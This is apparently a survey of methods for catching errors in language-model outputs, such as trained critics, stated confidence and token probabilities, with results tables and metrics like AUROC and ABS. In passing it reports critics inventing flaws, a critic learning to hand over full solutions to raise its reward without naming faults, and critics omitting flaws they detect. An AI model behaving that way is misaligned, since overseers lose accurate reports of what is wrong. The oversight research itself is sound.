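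On summaries, the model seemed to detect flaws that it did not put into words. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the model may instead have recognised writing styles that tend to go with flawed summaries, without identifying the flaws. Either way, a written critique can omit information that the probabilities would have revealed.

### CriticGPT and invented flaws

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on the harder task of finding bugs in code from ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the model.

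To train the critic, contractors first added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

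Inserting bugs made critiques easier for the contractors to grade, because someone who knows where a bug is can tell whether a critique mentions it. A person reading unaltered code may also miss the bug, or be unable to verify an obscure complaint. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

The main comparison was with human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural errors. The natural errors are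 closer to what an overseer faces, but a person had already noticed each of them, so they are a weak test of whether critics find what people miss.

The critiques also included invented problems. The more complaints a critique contained, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also a false or trivial one. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but still far more than the human reviewers.

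McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable with a search. A program forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, tries several continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. From the resulting 28 critiques, it picks the one with the highest score:

score = reward + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose each critique's total is its reward plus λ times its number of comments. One critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 0.7. With λ = 0.05, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95. With λ = 0.2, the longer one does, 1.7 to 1.4. Raising λ thus has a similar effect to lowering the threshold on an error score.

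Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted or edited its comments produced reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. Their reviews still contained more invented problems than those of contractors working alone.

CriticGPT also found errors outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a human had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When CriticGPT claimed a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped people see errors, because CriticGPT had selected the suspicious answers in the first group.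 That selection is also useful to an overseer, but it meant contractors had to review the other 76% of flagged answers without agreeing that there was a substantial problem.

### Trained critics in 2025 and 2026

Code review has since become the main practical use of written critiques. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding models write more than people can check, and that developers can't assume the code is trustworthy. In response, OpenAI trained another model to review code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every proposed change to the company's own code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. It works much better when it can read the whole codebase than when it is given only the changed lines. With the whole codebase, it can look up how the rest of the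 program uses a function, an advantage that a perplexity score can't easily match.

The 80% figure is good evidence that developers find the comments worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

Code review benchmarks score a critic on precision, the share of its comments that match a real issue, and recall, the share of real issues that it finds. If a program has four bugs and a critic makes five comments, two of which describe real bugs, its precision is 40% and its recall 50%. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) also weights issues by severity, so that a critical issue counts eight times as much as a minor one. Without such weights, a critic could score well by finding many minor issues while missing a critical one.

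By these measures, automated review is far from complete. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and review software on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest recall, 23% to 29% with Claude 4.6 Opus and Qwen3.7-Max, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched a reference comment. With the newer Claude 4.8 Opus, its precision rose to 16% and its recall fell to 13%. The paper's own system had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. It uses a second pass that deletes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it.

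The true precision is probably higher, since the reference list may be incomplete and a comment that matches nothing on it may still be valid. The low recall is harder to dismiss, because even the configurations that wrote the most missed more than 70% of the listed issues, although newer models may do better.

Other researchers train critics on whether their feedback works. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards a critic when another model, which stays unchanged, completes its task using the critic's feedback. The paper's 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of a model of the same size by 25 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It also helped larger models that were not used in its training, including Kimi K3. This is one of the clearest signs that a critic can find problems that the other model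 would not have fixed alone.

But the reward doesn't require the critic to identify a fault. On self-contained tasks, the critic sometimes learned to write out a complete solution for the other model to copy. This raises the score, but a human overseer learns little about what was wrong. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, which a critic receives only if it names a real weakness, the generator acts on the feedback, and that aspect of the answer improves.

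Reinforcement learning can also train a critic using only labels. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter critic to detect mistakes in reading data from tables. The critic first imitates 2,000 examples from a stronger model, because without them it produced malformed verdicts. Reinforcement learning on 5,712 more examples then rewards correct verdicts without scoring the reasoning. This stage avoids the expense of reference critiques, but a critic that reaches the right verdict through a bad argument earns the same reward as one that finds the mistake.

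### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In the coat example, a critic might have written: "Step 1 is wrong, because 25% of €80 is €25. Verdict: flawed." The verdict is right, but the reason is false. An AUROC computed from verdicts would count this critique as a success, which is fine if the overseer only wants to pick answers for review. But the critique is worse than a bare warning for a reviewer who relies on it to locate the fault, because it directs attention to the one step that is correct. A critic that calls most answers flawed will also produce many right verdicts backed by false reasons.

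FindTheFlaws tests for this by comparing each critique with an expert's account of the error. Its hardest science problems come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Recchia and colleagues prepared a correct solution and a flawed one for each of 191 questions. A model drafted the flawed solutions. Experts, most with doctorates, revised these drafts so that the error was subtle but it was clear where it first appeared. Critics judged both versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a critic, then checked whether each critic had described the error the expert had marked.

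| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged | Expert's error named | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

GPT-4o flagged 137 flawed solutions but named the error the expert had found in only 75 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged most of the flawed solutions but also most of the correct ones, so about two in five of its warnings were false alarms. Llama, the only open-weight model of the five, named the fewest errors.

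Some of the mismatches are probably disagreements over which step counts as the first error. When Recchia and colleagues showed a model both the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, its description of the first error agreed with the expert's only 74% of the time. Compared with that, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65% is quite good, but GPT-4o's 41% is not. The false alarms in the last column don't depend on this grading.

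The same critics did much better on other tasks. On competition programming problems, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, flagged 98% of the faulty programs and only about 3% of the working ones. Half of the programs were faulty, and Recchia and colleagues chose those because GPT-4 had missed their bugs. On difficult medical questions, o3-mini identified the error in 66% of flawed answers, while Llama identified it in 5%. An individual doctor identified it in 34%, although the doctors often disagreed with each other. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of critic, which favours a method that can use any model.

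Checking a critique whose conclusion is correct seems to be much harder than confirming a mistake in arithmetic. In FindTheFlaws, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 programs worked, and Recchia and colleagues had human programmers examine those that reached the right conclusion. The programmers found fault with 323 of them. That share doesn't measure how often GPT-4 normally argues badly, because some of the prompts had told it which conclusion to argue for. When other models had to find the faults in a set of 314 such arguments, the best of them, o3-mini, described the fault that the programmers had marked in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the weakest model and 26% for a second human programmer. Part of the difficulty is that an argument can have several faults, and people mark different ones.

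### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

Critiques are one kind of black-box check. An overseer can also ask the generator how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Both are simpler than a critique, but neither shows a reviewer where the error is. Checking for agreement also requires new answers from the generator, while a critic can examine a single finished output even if the generator is no longer available.

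Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 such methods. They used four models, Qwen3 with 4 and with 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and up to 500 questions from each of four datasets. On the three datasets with open-ended questions, the mean AUROC was:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
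| Stated confidence, hedging words | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence, one number after reasoning | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence, spread over several candidate answers | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five answers | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Best combination of confidence and agreement | 0.83 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 0.72 |

The best way to elicit confidence in a single reply was to have the model list several candidate answers and divide 100% among them, with a share for "none of the above". This makes the model weigh alternatives, and it did about as well as comparing five separate answers. Averaging confidence over repeated answers did better. The best combination asked for confidence under prompts calling for different degrees of caution, and gave a high score only if both the answer and the confidence stayed stable.

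Stated confidence scores are often far off. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the smallest Qwen model answered only 26% of questions correctly, and its single stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 64 percentage points. Averaging over five answers halved the error to 32 points. But on conversational questions, averaging increased GPT-5-mini's error from 1 point to 11.

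The last method in the table, ArgLLMs, comes closest to a written critique. The model writes arguments that support or attack an answer, rates how plausible each one is, and a formula combines the ratings. If c is the answer's initial rating, s the strength of the support and a the strength of the attack:

confidence = c + (s − a)(1 − c) if s > a, and c + (s − a)c otherwise

An answer with an initial rating of 0.6, support of 0.5 and an attack of 0.8 ends at 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42, where 0.3 is the attack minus the support. This method did no better than asking for a single number, which Wang and Zhang attribute to overconfident initial ratings and arguments about side issues.

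The result is evidence against the idea that writing more about an answer always helps to judge it. It is weaker evidence against critiques of proofs or programs. When a trivia answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know, there is nothing to work through, and the critic here was the same model that generated the answers, so it had the same gaps in its knowledge. Written reasoning did help on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Having the model write a justification for every option before rating them gave a mean AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for a single stated confidence.

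## A direct comparison on six labelling tasks

Wang and Zhang compared only methods that work with text. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) also let critics use token probabilities, and tested both approaches on the same outputs, which are labels such as "cat" for a photo. Their slides give content moderation as the motivating example. Moderation software learns from large labelled datasets. Labelling these by hand is expensive, and some of the material can harm the people who view it.

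In the procedure, GPT-4o labels every item after reasoning step by step. A critic then gives each label an error score. People review the labels in order of that score, most suspect first, and correct the wrong ones until they run out of time. In the slides' example, checking 20% of the labels fixes about 60% of the errors.

The six datasets differ a lot in size and difficulty:

| Dataset | What GPT-4o has to identify | Possible labels | Items | GPT-4o's error rate |
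|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | the object or animal in a small photo | 10 | 50,000 | 11.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | the type of clothing in a picture | 10 | 60,000 | 21.8% |
| Stanford Cars | the model of a car in a photo | 196 | 8,143 | 9.6% |
| Emotion | the emotion in a tweet | 4 | 3,257 | 18.0% |
| Irony | whether a tweet is ironic | 2 | 2,862 | 33.8% |
| VQA-RAD | the answer to a yes/no question about a medical scan | 2 | 940 | 30.2% |

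Six models that accept images acted as critics. The three closed models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three with open weights were LLaVA-OneVision (72 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) and InternVL2.5 (78 billion). As a critic, GPT-4o checked its own labels.

### Seven ways to score a label

Four of the scoring methods are black-box checks, so they work with all six critics. In the simplest, a direct estimate, the critic sees the item, the possible labels and GPT-4o's choice, and returns only a probability of error to three decimal places. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes its reasoning before giving the probability. With the five-level choice, it also reasons first, but then picks a level from 1 ("correct") to 5 ("incorrect"), where 3 means "not sure". Many labels get the same level, and the procedure picks among them at random.

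The fourth prompt is called devil's advocate. The critic receives the reasoning GPT-4o wrote for its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. Despite its name, the prompt contains no instruction to argue against the label.

The other three methods need token probabilities, so Lin, Shi and colleagues used them only with the open-weight models. One method uses the critic's verdict probability without any prior reasoning as the score, and another uses the verdict probability after the critic has reasoned in writing.

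The last method uses the perplexity of the critic's reasoning. The critic writes its reasoning and then a "yes" or "no", and both determine the label's place in the queue. Suppose it judges four labels:

| Label | Is it wrong? | Perplexity of the reasoning | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.3 | 1 |
| B | yes | 2.1 | 2 |
| C | no | 2.4 | 3 |
| D | no | 1.2 | 4 |

The rule puts every label the critic calls wrong ahead of every label it calls right, and uses perplexity only to order the labels within each group. It treats low perplexity as a sign that the critic is sure of its verdict, so the labels with the lowest perplexity come first among those called wrong and last among those called right.

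### Area under budget sensitivity

Lin, Shi and colleagues didn't want their results to depend on how many labels people have time to review, so they averaged over all possible budgets. If reviewers check a share b of the labels, the quality gain is:

gain(b) = (accuracy after review − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

This is the share of GPT-4o's errors that the reviewers have fixed, assuming that they are always right. The area under budget sensitivity, or ABS, is the average gain as b goes from 0 to 1:

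ABS = ∫₀¹ gain(b) db

In the AUROC example, the five answers, from most to least suspicious, were wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Reviewing the first fixes half of the errors, reviewing the second fixes none, and reviewing the third fixes the rest. With straight lines between these points, the ABS is 0.70.

Random review has an ABS of 0.5 because a random share b of the labels contains, on average, a share b of the errors. So gain(b) = b, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2.

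Even a perfect critic doesn't reach 1, because people need time to work through the errors. If e is the error rate, every review finds an error until b = e, so the gain rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays there:

ABS = ∫₀ᵉ (b/e) db + ∫ₑ¹ 1 db = e/2 + (1 − e) = 1 − e/2

The maximum is therefore 0.95 on Stanford Cars but only 0.83 on Irony, where GPT-4o makes more mistakes. This makes raw scores hard to compare across datasets. But ABS has a simple relation to AUROC:

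ABS = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

This follows because ABS is the chance that a randomly chosen error comes before another randomly chosen label in the queue. The other label is also wrong with probability e, in which case each is equally likely to come first. It is right with probability 1 − e, in which case the chance that the error comes first is the AUROC. In the example with five answers, this gives 0.4/2 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.70, as before.

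### Results from text alone

The table shows the best scores that Lin, Shi and colleagues obtained with the four black-box prompts, along with the AUROC that the formula above implies.

| Dataset | ABS of a perfect critic | Best closed critic | Best open-weight critic | AUROC, closed and open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.94 | 0.783 (GPT-4o) | 0.803 (InternVL2.5) | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.89 | 0.720 (Gemini) | 0.664 (InternVL2.5) | 0.78 and 0.71 |
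| Stanford Cars | 0.95 | 0.709 (Gemini) | 0.609 (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.73 and 0.62 |
| Emotion | 0.91 | 0.729 (Gemini) | 0.689 (InternVL2.5) | 0.78 and 0.73 |
| Irony | 0.83 | 0.632 (Claude) | 0.559 (InternVL2.5) | 0.70 and 0.59 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.85 | 0.650 (Claude) | 0.646 (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0.71 and 0.71 |

A closed model had the highest score on five of the six datasets, although the lead on VQA-RAD was tiny. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the open-weight InternVL2.5 averaged 0.642 over the six datasets, which was higher than Claude (0.633) but lower than Gemini (0.683) and GPT-4o (0.669). The other two models averaged about 0.60. Claude was strong on tweets and medical questions but weak at checking labels for pictures, where InternVL2.5 beat it on all three datasets.

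Reasoning in writing usually helped. The chain-of-thought prompt beat the direct estimate in 30 of the 36 combinations of critic and dataset. The largest improvement was Gemini's on CIFAR10, from 0.542 to 0.767. Lin, Shi and colleagues suggest that finding an error takes explicit reasoning, while labelling depends more on recognising patterns. GPT-4o was the only model whose labels improved on every task when it reasoned first. Seeing GPT-4o's reasoning helped less reliably. Compared with the chain-of-thought prompt, the devil's advocate prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on five datasets but lowered GPT-4o's on four.

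The choice of critic mattered less for the final product, a small classifier trained on the corrected labels. On Stanford Cars, the classifier reached 86.2% accuracy with Gemini as the critic and 85.2% with Claude, although their ABS scores were far apart at 0.709 and 0.532. The choice matters more for an overseer who has to catch individual errors.

### What token probabilities added

Open-weight critics often scored higher when Lin, Shi and colleagues used the critics' token probabilities, particularly with the immediate verdict and the perplexity of the reasoning. InternVL2.5 improved most consistently, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL gained less. The paper shows these scores in bar charts without values, so the exact gains are unclear.

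This is evidence for the first of the two comparisons, between a model with its probabilities and the same model without them. The test is imperfect because the prompts also differ. InternVL2.5 has to answer the black-box prompts with a number or a level, and the white-box prompts with "yes" or "no". It may be better at answering a yes/no question than at estimating a probability to three decimal places, which would improve its white-box score for reasons unrelated to access.

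Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, avoided this problem by scoring the same kind of reply in two ways. They had an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, label texts and write a confidence from 0 to 100 for each of its own labels. On one dataset it used only eight different numbers, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues then averaged over the digits that the model could have written, much as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* averages ratings:

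confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Suppose the model writes "95" after giving the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the 5 is certain. The weighted confidence is 63 + 24 + 5 = 92. Weighting the digits this way raised the mean AUROC over four datasets only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. The practical benefit was larger when an overseer needed to meet a particular threshold. To get at least 98% accuracy on the labels it kept, the overseer had to reject 39.7% of all labels with the plain numbers but only 28.1% with the weighted ones. Much of this benefit came from separating labels that had the same written confidence.

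White-box methods do less well in the second comparison, between the best open-weight model with probabilities and the best closed model without them. They beat the best black-box score on only two of the six datasets. Lin, Shi and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are more promising in practice for now.

That conclusion is reasonable advice for someone choosing among these six models, but it says little about the value of token probabilities. Moving from the best closed critic to an open-weight critic with probabilities changes both the model and the access. The difference in score has two parts:

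open with probabilities − closed without = (open with − open without) + (open without − closed without)

The first bracket is the effect of access and the second is the effect of the model. On Stanford Cars, the second is 0.609 − 0.709 = −0.100, so token probabilities would have to raise the best open-weight score by 0.100 to match the closed model's. The gain needed is 0.073 on Irony, 0.056 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.040 on Emotion and 0.004 on VQA-RAD. Probabilities could therefore improve open-weight critics on every dataset and still leave them scoring below a closed model on most.

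Lin, Shi and colleagues' explanation implies the same thing. They attribute the inconsistent results mainly to white-box methods being unable to use the powerful closed models, and they conjecture that white-box methods might win consistently if an open-weight model became as capable.

The best black-box score on CIFAR10 came from InternVL2.5, an open-weight model. Open-weight critics, with either method, therefore beat the closed ones on two or three datasets, depending on whether CIFAR10 was one of the two white-box wins. The comparison slightly favours black-box methods, because their best score on each dataset is the highest of 24, from six models and four prompts, whereas the best white-box score is the highest of nine. With noisy scores, the highest tends to rise by luck as the number of scores increases.

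Testing a closed critic with its token probabilities would have helped to separate the two effects. The study treats all three closed models as returning only text, but OpenAI did provide token probabilities for at least part of this family. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues recorded them from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller closed model, in *The Confident Liar* (2026). If a strong closed critic gained as much from its verdict probability as InternVL2.5 did, the case for access to these probabilities would be much stronger.

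The study also leaves out cross-model perplexity, which may be the best white-box method for labels. All three of its methods use probabilities from the critic's verdict or reasoning. In Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice test, cross-model perplexity did far better than the verdict probability. The models in that test were much smaller, so the gap might be narrower with critics of 70 billion parameters, but the study probably underestimates what an overseer could get from open weights.

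### Does fluent reasoning mean a reliable verdict?

The perplexity method assumes that a critic is more likely to be right when it assigns high probability to the reasoning it writes. Keramati and colleagues offer limited support for this. In their experiment, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a score range for a school essay and another criticised the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated both texts and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence. Measures based on token probabilities detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.804 in the arguments but only 0.634 in the critiques.

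Keramati and colleagues suggest that even a sound critique is less predictable because the critic has many possible objections to choose from. Both AUROCs are probably optimistic, because they tried many measures and reported the strongest results. They also measured the quality of the critic's text, which isn't quite the same as whether the essay's argument was wrong. Still, their results suggest that perplexity is less informative about critiques than about the text being criticised.

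A different problem with long reasoning is that confidence scores may reflect a solution's length rather than its correctness. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small open-weight reasoning model write 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems. One common score averages token confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. On competition problems, this score separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter solutions reached 0.715. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance, and the same was true of mean confidence over the whole solution.

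Mallappa's confidence measure uses the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so it differs from perplexity, and it was applied to solutions, not critiques. The critics in *ACT as Human* could write at most 500 tokens, which limits how much length can affect the results. But a current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its verdict. Anyone ranking its verdicts by the perplexity of that reasoning should first check whether token count works just as well.

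### VQA-RAD: 283 errors and 283 reviews

GPT-4o answered 69.85% of the 940 questions about medical scans correctly, which leaves about 283 errors. Lin, Shi and colleagues set the number of reviews equal to the number of errors, so a perfect critic would lead the reviewers to all 283. The actual critics did as follows:

| Critic | Errors found in 283 reviews | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
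| Qwen2.5-VL (open-weight) | 170 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 160 | 86.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 159 | 86.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (open-weight) | 158 | 86.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 153 | 86.1% |
| InternVL2.5 (open-weight) | 149 | 85.7% |
| Random choice | 85 | 78.9% |

Reviewing 283 labels at random would find about 85 errors (283 × 0.3015), so every critic was far better than chance. With Qwen2.5-VL, 60% of the reviews found an error. The other 113 reviews went to correct labels, and 113 errors remained in the dataset.

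Contrary to the general ranking, an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, came first here, but its lead over GPT-4o is only ten errors and could easily be luck. The table also covers only one budget, about 30% of the dataset. Averaged over all budgets, Claude's best prompt scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL's (0.650 to 0.646). Lin, Shi and colleagues don't specify which prompt produced the counts in the table, so the counts aren't evidence that Qwen2.5-VL benefited from its token probabilities.

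The near tie fits the view that the model matters more than the type of access. VQA-RAD is the dataset on which LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model, gave the most accurate answers of all six. Across the datasets Lin, Shi and colleagues examined, models that labelled more accurately also tended to be better critics. When a question has only two possible answers, checking GPT-4o's "yes" amounts to answering the question again, so this link is unsurprising.

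In the same test, errors were much harder to find on other datasets. On Stanford Cars, GPT-4o made about 778 errors. Reviewing the same number of labels, selected using GPT-4o's own critiques, found only 184 of them. Using the best other critic raised this to 264. On Irony, GPT-4o's self-criticism found about 376 of 967 errors, slightly more than the 327 found by random selection, while the best other critic found 512.

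### How far the results generalise

All six tasks are classification tasks, where the model outputs only a label from a fixed list. A label has no steps for a critic to check, unlike a proof or a program, so written critiques probably have less chance to help in this study than in many real uses. The study also can't show whether a critique identifies the faulty part of a long answer. Lin, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test summaries or open-ended questions, and suggest splitting a summary into separate claims and scoring each one.

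The main results come from single runs, but Lin, Shi and colleagues repeated some tests five times on subsets with 100 items per label. Most standard deviations were within two percentage points, and the ranking of the models didn't change. That is reassuring about the gap of 0.100 on Stanford Cars, but not about the gap of 0.004 on VQA-RAD. The repeats covered only the chain-of-thought prompt and the immediate verdict probability, so they don't show how stable the gains from perplexity were.

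The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can reverse the order. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to check translations of English sentences into formal logic, more than 40% of which were wrong. The critic judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and reviewers checked the uncertain ones first, then the incorrect ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, reduced the reviewers' work more than the closed GPT-4o-mini did, without using token probabilities. GPT-4o-mini was old and inexpensive by then, so this comparison, too, depends on which models the researchers chose.

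With Gemma as the critic, the 275 items from FOLIO, one of the two datasets, reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed 20% of them. In random order, people would have had to review 76%. Good ranking can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy started at 57.5% and correcting 20% of the items can raise it to at most 77.5%. The rest came from the critic, which wrote a replacement for each formula it didn't accept.

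## Whether the two signals catch different errors

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still catch different errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and token probabilities and a critic each catch 60 of them. If they catch the same 60, an overseer gains nothing by using both. If the critic catches all 40 that the probabilities miss, together they catch all 100. If the two catch errors independently, the critic catches 60% of those 40, for a total of 84.

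The overlap between the errors that the two signals catch determines how much token probabilities help someone who already has a critic. To measure it, researchers need both signals for the same answers from the same model. Most experiments of this kind replace the written critique with something simpler, such as hedging words, a stated confidence score or a one-letter verdict, so they provide only indirect evidence about critiques.

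### Hedging words in 80 models

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) scored answers from 80 models in three ways. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. In a single prompt, they asked the model for a short step-by-step explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if it was unsure.

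The token-probability score was the geometric mean of the probabilities over the response, and the second score was the stated number. For the third, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the response with the number removed and rated how certain it sounded. Averaged over all 80 models, this hedging score was roughly 10% better than the next best method, both in AUROC and in calibration error. The average hides large differences between models, as these AUROCs show:

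| Model | Share of answers right | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 84% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The weakest model has one of the best hedging scores, which is suspicious. Tao and colleagues looked into this and found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. For small models, then, the hedging score partly reflected malformed answers, which an overseer could find with a simple format check. For GPT-4.1, hedging only tied with the stated number, and for several Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, token probabilities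 were better than either.

Tao and colleagues also dropped 17% of responses on average because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them. The smallest Qwen model produced up to 5,000 invalid responses to about 12,000 questions, so its scores cover only the answers that roughly followed the format.

The hedging score may also depend on what Llama 4 Maverick knows. The model saw the question along with the response, and it answers 79% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Although the prompt told it to judge only the wording, its own knowledge may have led it to give lower ratings to wrong answers. Part of the score's advantage would then come from Maverick's knowledge rather than the generator's hedging. Tao and colleagues tested the scoring on hedged statements about everyday events that no reader could check, so their test can't reveal this problem.

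They also compared how the three methods ranked the 80 models. Models with a high AUROC for one method often had a lower AUROC for another, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the methods capture distinct information. This is weak evidence about individual answers, because two methods could suit different models and still miss the same errors within any one model.

### Stated and internal confidence on the same items

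In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open-weight models to do eight classification tasks and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They then correlated these ratings with the probabilities the models gave their chosen options. The correlation across items averaged only 0.135, and it was 0.48 when they averaged both signals over whole combinations of task, model and prompt. Models that state more confidence overall also tend to have higher probabilities, but this is little help in deciding which individual answers to distrust.

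When the correlation is low, one signal may add to the other, but it could also be that one of them contains very little information. If a model writes 8 or 10 after nearly every answer, its stated confidence varies too little to correlate with much, and adding it to the probabilities won't help. Zhang and colleagues often found such narrow ranges. The smaller models without instruction tuning mostly wrote numbers around 8 or 10, while the larger instruction-tuned models gave their chosen option a probability close to 1.

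High agreement can be misleading too. On Ruin Names, a task about humorous edits of names, accuracy was fairly low, but stated and internal confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence may have depended on how familiar an edited name looked. If so, the two signals were wrong on the same answers, and an overseer who treated them as independent evidence would have trusted those answers more.

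### A model's later verdict on its own answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines which of its errors a model later rejects. Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and chose one of ten confidence levels for each, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Given each question and its own answer in a separate prompt, it then replied "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct.

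The two confidence signals detected errors about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the answer's average log probability and 0.74 for the stated confidence. But they differed a lot in how well they predicted the model's later verdict. Log probability alone had an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832.

This increase shows that stated confidence and the later verdict have something in common that the log probability lacks. It does not show that an overseer who combined the two signals would catch more errors, because the target was the model's own "Y" or "N", which was often wrong.

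Among the 1,764 wrong answers, log probability hardly predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48 in one analysis and 0.53 in another. Stated confidence did much better, at 0.74 and 0.70. Gemma apparently rejected errors with high log probability about as often as those with low log probability. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's verdict can catch errors that its generation probabilities miss.

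However, Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, as well as 98% of its right ones. Its verdicts therefore caught roughly 560 errors and missed the other 1,200, while raising about 110 false alarms. An overseer could trust most of these warnings but could not rely on a "Y" to mean that an answer was right.

Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model evaluates an answer separately once the answer is complete. In this experiment Gemma always wrote its most likely token, so its probabilities always favoured the answer it gave. The probabilities could show that another answer was nearly as likely, but not that it was better. Once the answer is complete, the model can process all of it together with the question. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

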